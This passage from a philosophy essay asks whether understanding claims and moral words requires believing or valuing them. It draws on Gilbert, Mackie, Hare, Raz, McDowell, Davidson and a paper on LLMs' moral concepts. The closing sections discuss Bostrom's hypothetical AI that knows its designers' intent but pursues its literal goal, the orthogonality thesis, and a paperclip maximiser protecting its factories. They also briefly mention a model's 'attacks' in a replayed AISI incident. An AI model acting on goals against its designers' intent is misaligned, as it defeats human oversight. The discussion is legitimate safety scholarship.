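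Another problem is that M contains the word "aether". If an empty name contributes nothing to a sentence, M makes no complete claim and cannot be true. Williamson raised this objection about phlogiston. We can answer it by treating "aether" as short for "the thing that fills space and carries light", as Russell would. Kripke's objections to Russell have less force here than for "Holmes", because physicists introduced "aether" as a name for whatever carries light. If they had found something that did, they would have had good reason to call it the aether.

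Deciding what belongs in T is harder. Stokes thought that the earth drags the aether along, while Hendrik Lorentz later took the aether to be at rest. If T includes dragging, Stokes and Lorentz had different concepts and were not disagreeing about the same thing. If T leaves it out, we need a reason for including some of a theory's claims and not others. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) uses the word "belief" to show why this matters. Some theories of the brain conflict with common assumptions about the internal causes of beliefs. Whether those theories imply that there are no beliefs depends on whether the assumptions are part of the definition of "belief".

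The choice can determine whether "aether" refers. In a 1920 lecture, Einstein said that space has physical properties in general relativity, and that in this sense there is an aether. If T required only that space have physical properties, S would be true. With the usual, richer description, S is false. A historian therefore has to know roughly which claims were central to the theory before denying that the aether existed.

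Boghossian acknowledges that the method also has a limit. M contains "if", so people must already understand "if" to accept M, and cannot learn the word by accepting a conditional about it. He concludes that people must accept modus ponens outright to have the concept, which is why McGee's example is so troublesome for him. The word "aether" does not raise this difficulty, and neither do most words for things in the world.

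### Whether people first believe what they read

Even if understanding a claim does not logically require believing it, people might be unable to understand a claim without believing it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people accept a claim in the act of comprehending it and that rejecting it takes a further step, a view he traced to Spinoza. He contrasted this with Descartes's view that people first understand a claim and then judge whether it is true.

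In Gilbert's best-known experiment, volunteers read statements about words that supposedly came from the Hopi language, such as "A monishna is a star". After each statement they learned whether it was true or false. Sometimes a tone sounded and they had to press a button, which interrupted their thinking. The volunteers later remembered many of the interrupted false statements as true, but interruption had little effect on their memory of true statements. We would expect this if rejecting a statement is a separate step that the tone can prevent.

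Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the experiment with plausible and implausible claims about the real world. For plausible claims, people mistook false ones for true more often than the reverse, as Gilbert's account predicts. For implausible claims, they more often mistook true ones for false. As Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) note in *Plausibility matters*, people can assign some plausibility to most claims they meet in real life, but the statements about "monishna" gave participants little basis for doing so. People who forget a claim's label may guess from how plausible the claim seems. That would explain both patterns without assuming that they believed every claim at first.

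Hasson and colleagues (2005) also concluded that people may be able to suspend belief in a claim they understand. But Gilbert's view still has defenders. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* cites evidence that people who take in information while distracted later use it as a premise in their reasoning. A defender could also argue that people reject implausible claims too quickly for a tone to interrupt the process.

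The dispute matters less for lasting commitments than it may seem to. If Gilbert is right, someone who reads "The aether carries light" believes it for a moment, and a tired or distracted reader may go on believing it. But a historian who rejects the claim a second later still understands it, so on Gilbert's account understanding requires at most brief acceptance. The account also concerns claims that people read or hear, not their values.

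### Speaking from an outlook one rejects

Some people reject a whole way of talking and still understand it very well. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that ordinary moral judgements claim to describe objective requirements, which bind people regardless of what they want. He concluded that these judgements are false because he thought there were no such requirements. On his view, "wrong" is rather like "aether", which refers to nothing. If Mackie was mistaken about what moral judgements claim, he had a bad theory of moral language, but he could still have understood it. Williamson makes the same point about his experts.

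Mackie did not believe in objective moral facts, but he still had moral views and spent much of the same book discussing how people should live. His case is therefore evidence that people can understand moral language without believing in such facts, but not that they can understand it without having any values.

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare described a way to use moral words without making the judgement they normally express. A person can say that someone "ought" to visit the neighbours and mean only that people generally expect it. Hare compared this to putting the word in quotation marks. Such a remark reports other people's standards, so its truth depends on what those people accept.

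The legal philosopher Joseph Raz noticed a use of words like "should" and "have to" that does more than report opinion. A lawyer who thinks a tax unjust can tell a client, "You have to pay by January." The lawyer is stating what the law requires, and the statement could be true even if everyone had overlooked the deadline. In another of Raz's examples, a meat-eater warns a vegetarian friend at dinner, "You shouldn't eat that, it has meat in it." The meat-eater sees nothing wrong with eating meat but reasons correctly from the friend's principles. Raz called these detached statements. They have truth in a frame because they are correct according to the law or the friend's principles.

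Detached statements also raise a problem for McCullagh's proposal. The meat-eater's warning contains no phrase like "you believe that", so it looks like a direct use of "shouldn't". But the meat-eater does not accept the vegetarian's reasons. The important difference may therefore be whether speakers commit themselves to what they say, rather than whether they phrase it as a report.

### Applying "cruel" to new cases

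The meat-eater in Raz's example only needs to know which dishes contain meat to give the advice. It is harder to say what a person must recognise to use the word "cruel". Philosophers call such words thick because they both describe and evaluate. "Causes suffering on purpose" is a poor definition of "cruel" because it includes a physiotherapist who gives a painful treatment and leaves out an owner who lets a dog starve through indifference. We can revise the definition, but other cases may require more revisions.

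John McDowell argued that the acts a thick word covers may have nothing in common that someone could identify without considering the evaluation the word expresses. If so, an outsider who had memorised the community's past judgements would not know how to judge a new case. This is a better argument for a link between understanding and values than the one from "Boche", since anyone can tell who is German without having an opinion about Germans.

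Hare would reply that an outsider can learn the descriptive standard separately and use the word in quotation marks. Ramírez defends a more modest version of this reply, in which the standard does not have to be a physical description. "German" does not name a physical kind, but there are conditions for being German, and these are separate from anything people infer about Germans. Similarly, people who call an act cruel first have to check certain things about it, even if they have no other word for those things.

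According to Ramírez, Bernard Williams held that someone trained in a foreign community's thick words should accept its members' correct statements as true, but need not make those statements personally. Williams compared this to a culture where men and women use different words for the same things. Ramírez objects that the comparison fails if, as Williams thought, the evaluation is part of what a thick word states. Anyone who agreed that "That act was cruel" is true would then be agreeing that the act deserves condemnation, and could not go on to disown that judgment.

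This is a serious objection to Williams's position, but it doesn't apply to outsiders who make detached statements. An atheist who knows a religious community well can usually tell which new jokes its members would find blasphemous, and can say "That one is blasphemous" as a warning. To do this, the atheist has to imagine what the members hold sacred and why the joke would offend them. McDowell required only that outsiders try to make sense of a community's attitude, not that they share it. So even if he is right that thick words have no purely descriptive standard, his argument shows at most that outsiders need an imaginative grasp of other people's values.

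Davidson later argued that charity applies to values as well as beliefs, most directly in his 1984 lecture *Expressing Evaluations*. To learn a speaker's word for "better", an interpreter has to look at what the speaker chooses. If the speaker's preferences made no sense to the interpreter, the interpreter could not identify the word. This is the best argument for shared values, but like his argument about belief, it supports only a general overlap. Two people can agree that pain is bad, food is good and friends matter, and still disagree about whether a particular punishment is cruel.

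### Grasping values without adopting them

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, apply a theory of meaning to language models. On their theory, the concept of fairness consists of everything that "fairness" signifies and everything that signifies it, including impartiality and standards for judging behavior. Children acquire it by learning how these ideas connect in their society. A language model acquires a similar network of connections when training adjusts its weights to predict text. Pock and colleagues conclude that a model has a concept of morality before developers train it to follow particular values.

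They offer this as a philosophical argument and report no experiments. The argument depends on the training text being a good sample of what people think, and they acknowledge that societies with strong oral traditions leave little text for a model to learn from. They also say little about whether a concept's object exists. On their theory, "Hamlet" signifies certain experiences, so they don't need to ask whether the name has a real referent. Their account could therefore explain how a model understands Hamlet, but not how it might represent him as fictional.

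Pock and colleagues describe models without such training as already aligned with human values "in concept". Such models would not necessarily act on those values. Their training text contains many contradictory moral outlooks, so a model could not consistently be committed to all of them. Pock and colleagues regard this variety as an advantage, because it lets a model represent disagreements that later training may suppress. They discuss Delphi, a system that generates moral judgements, and imagine a similar model generating one that approves of helping a friend spread fake news. They suggest that researchers might treat this answer as evidence of a moral outlook that some people hold, before correcting it as an error. This is a sensible way to study moral opinion, but researchers must separate what a model can represent from what it should do.

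An argument in AI safety that predates modern chat models separates understanding what people mean from sharing their goals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system whose final goal is to make people happy, and which does so by implanting electrodes in their brains. The system may understand that its designers did not mean this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its designers meant, so the knowledge gives it no reason to stop. Bostrom also defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If he is right, a system could predict human moral judgements perfectly and use those predictions only to anticipate what people will do.

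Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive not to do it. This view, called motivational internalism, is compatible with Bostrom's argument because it links motivation to making moral judgements, not to understanding them. Bostrom's system could use "wrong" to report what people think, as Hare's speaker uses "ought", or to give detached advice, as Raz's lawyer does. An internalist could accept that the system understood morality perfectly but had made no moral judgements of its own.

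The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its attacks in the replayed UK AISI incident does not clearly show that the model understood values without adopting them. The harm may not have come up while the model worked, which is a different problem from having another goal.

Davidson's argument about values places only a weak limit on Bostrom's thesis. If nobody could make sense of anything a system chose, there would be no grounds for saying it had goals. But a system that wanted only to make paperclips would be easy to interpret. It would seek metal and energy, protect its factories and prefer accurate information to false information, as people do for their own purposes.
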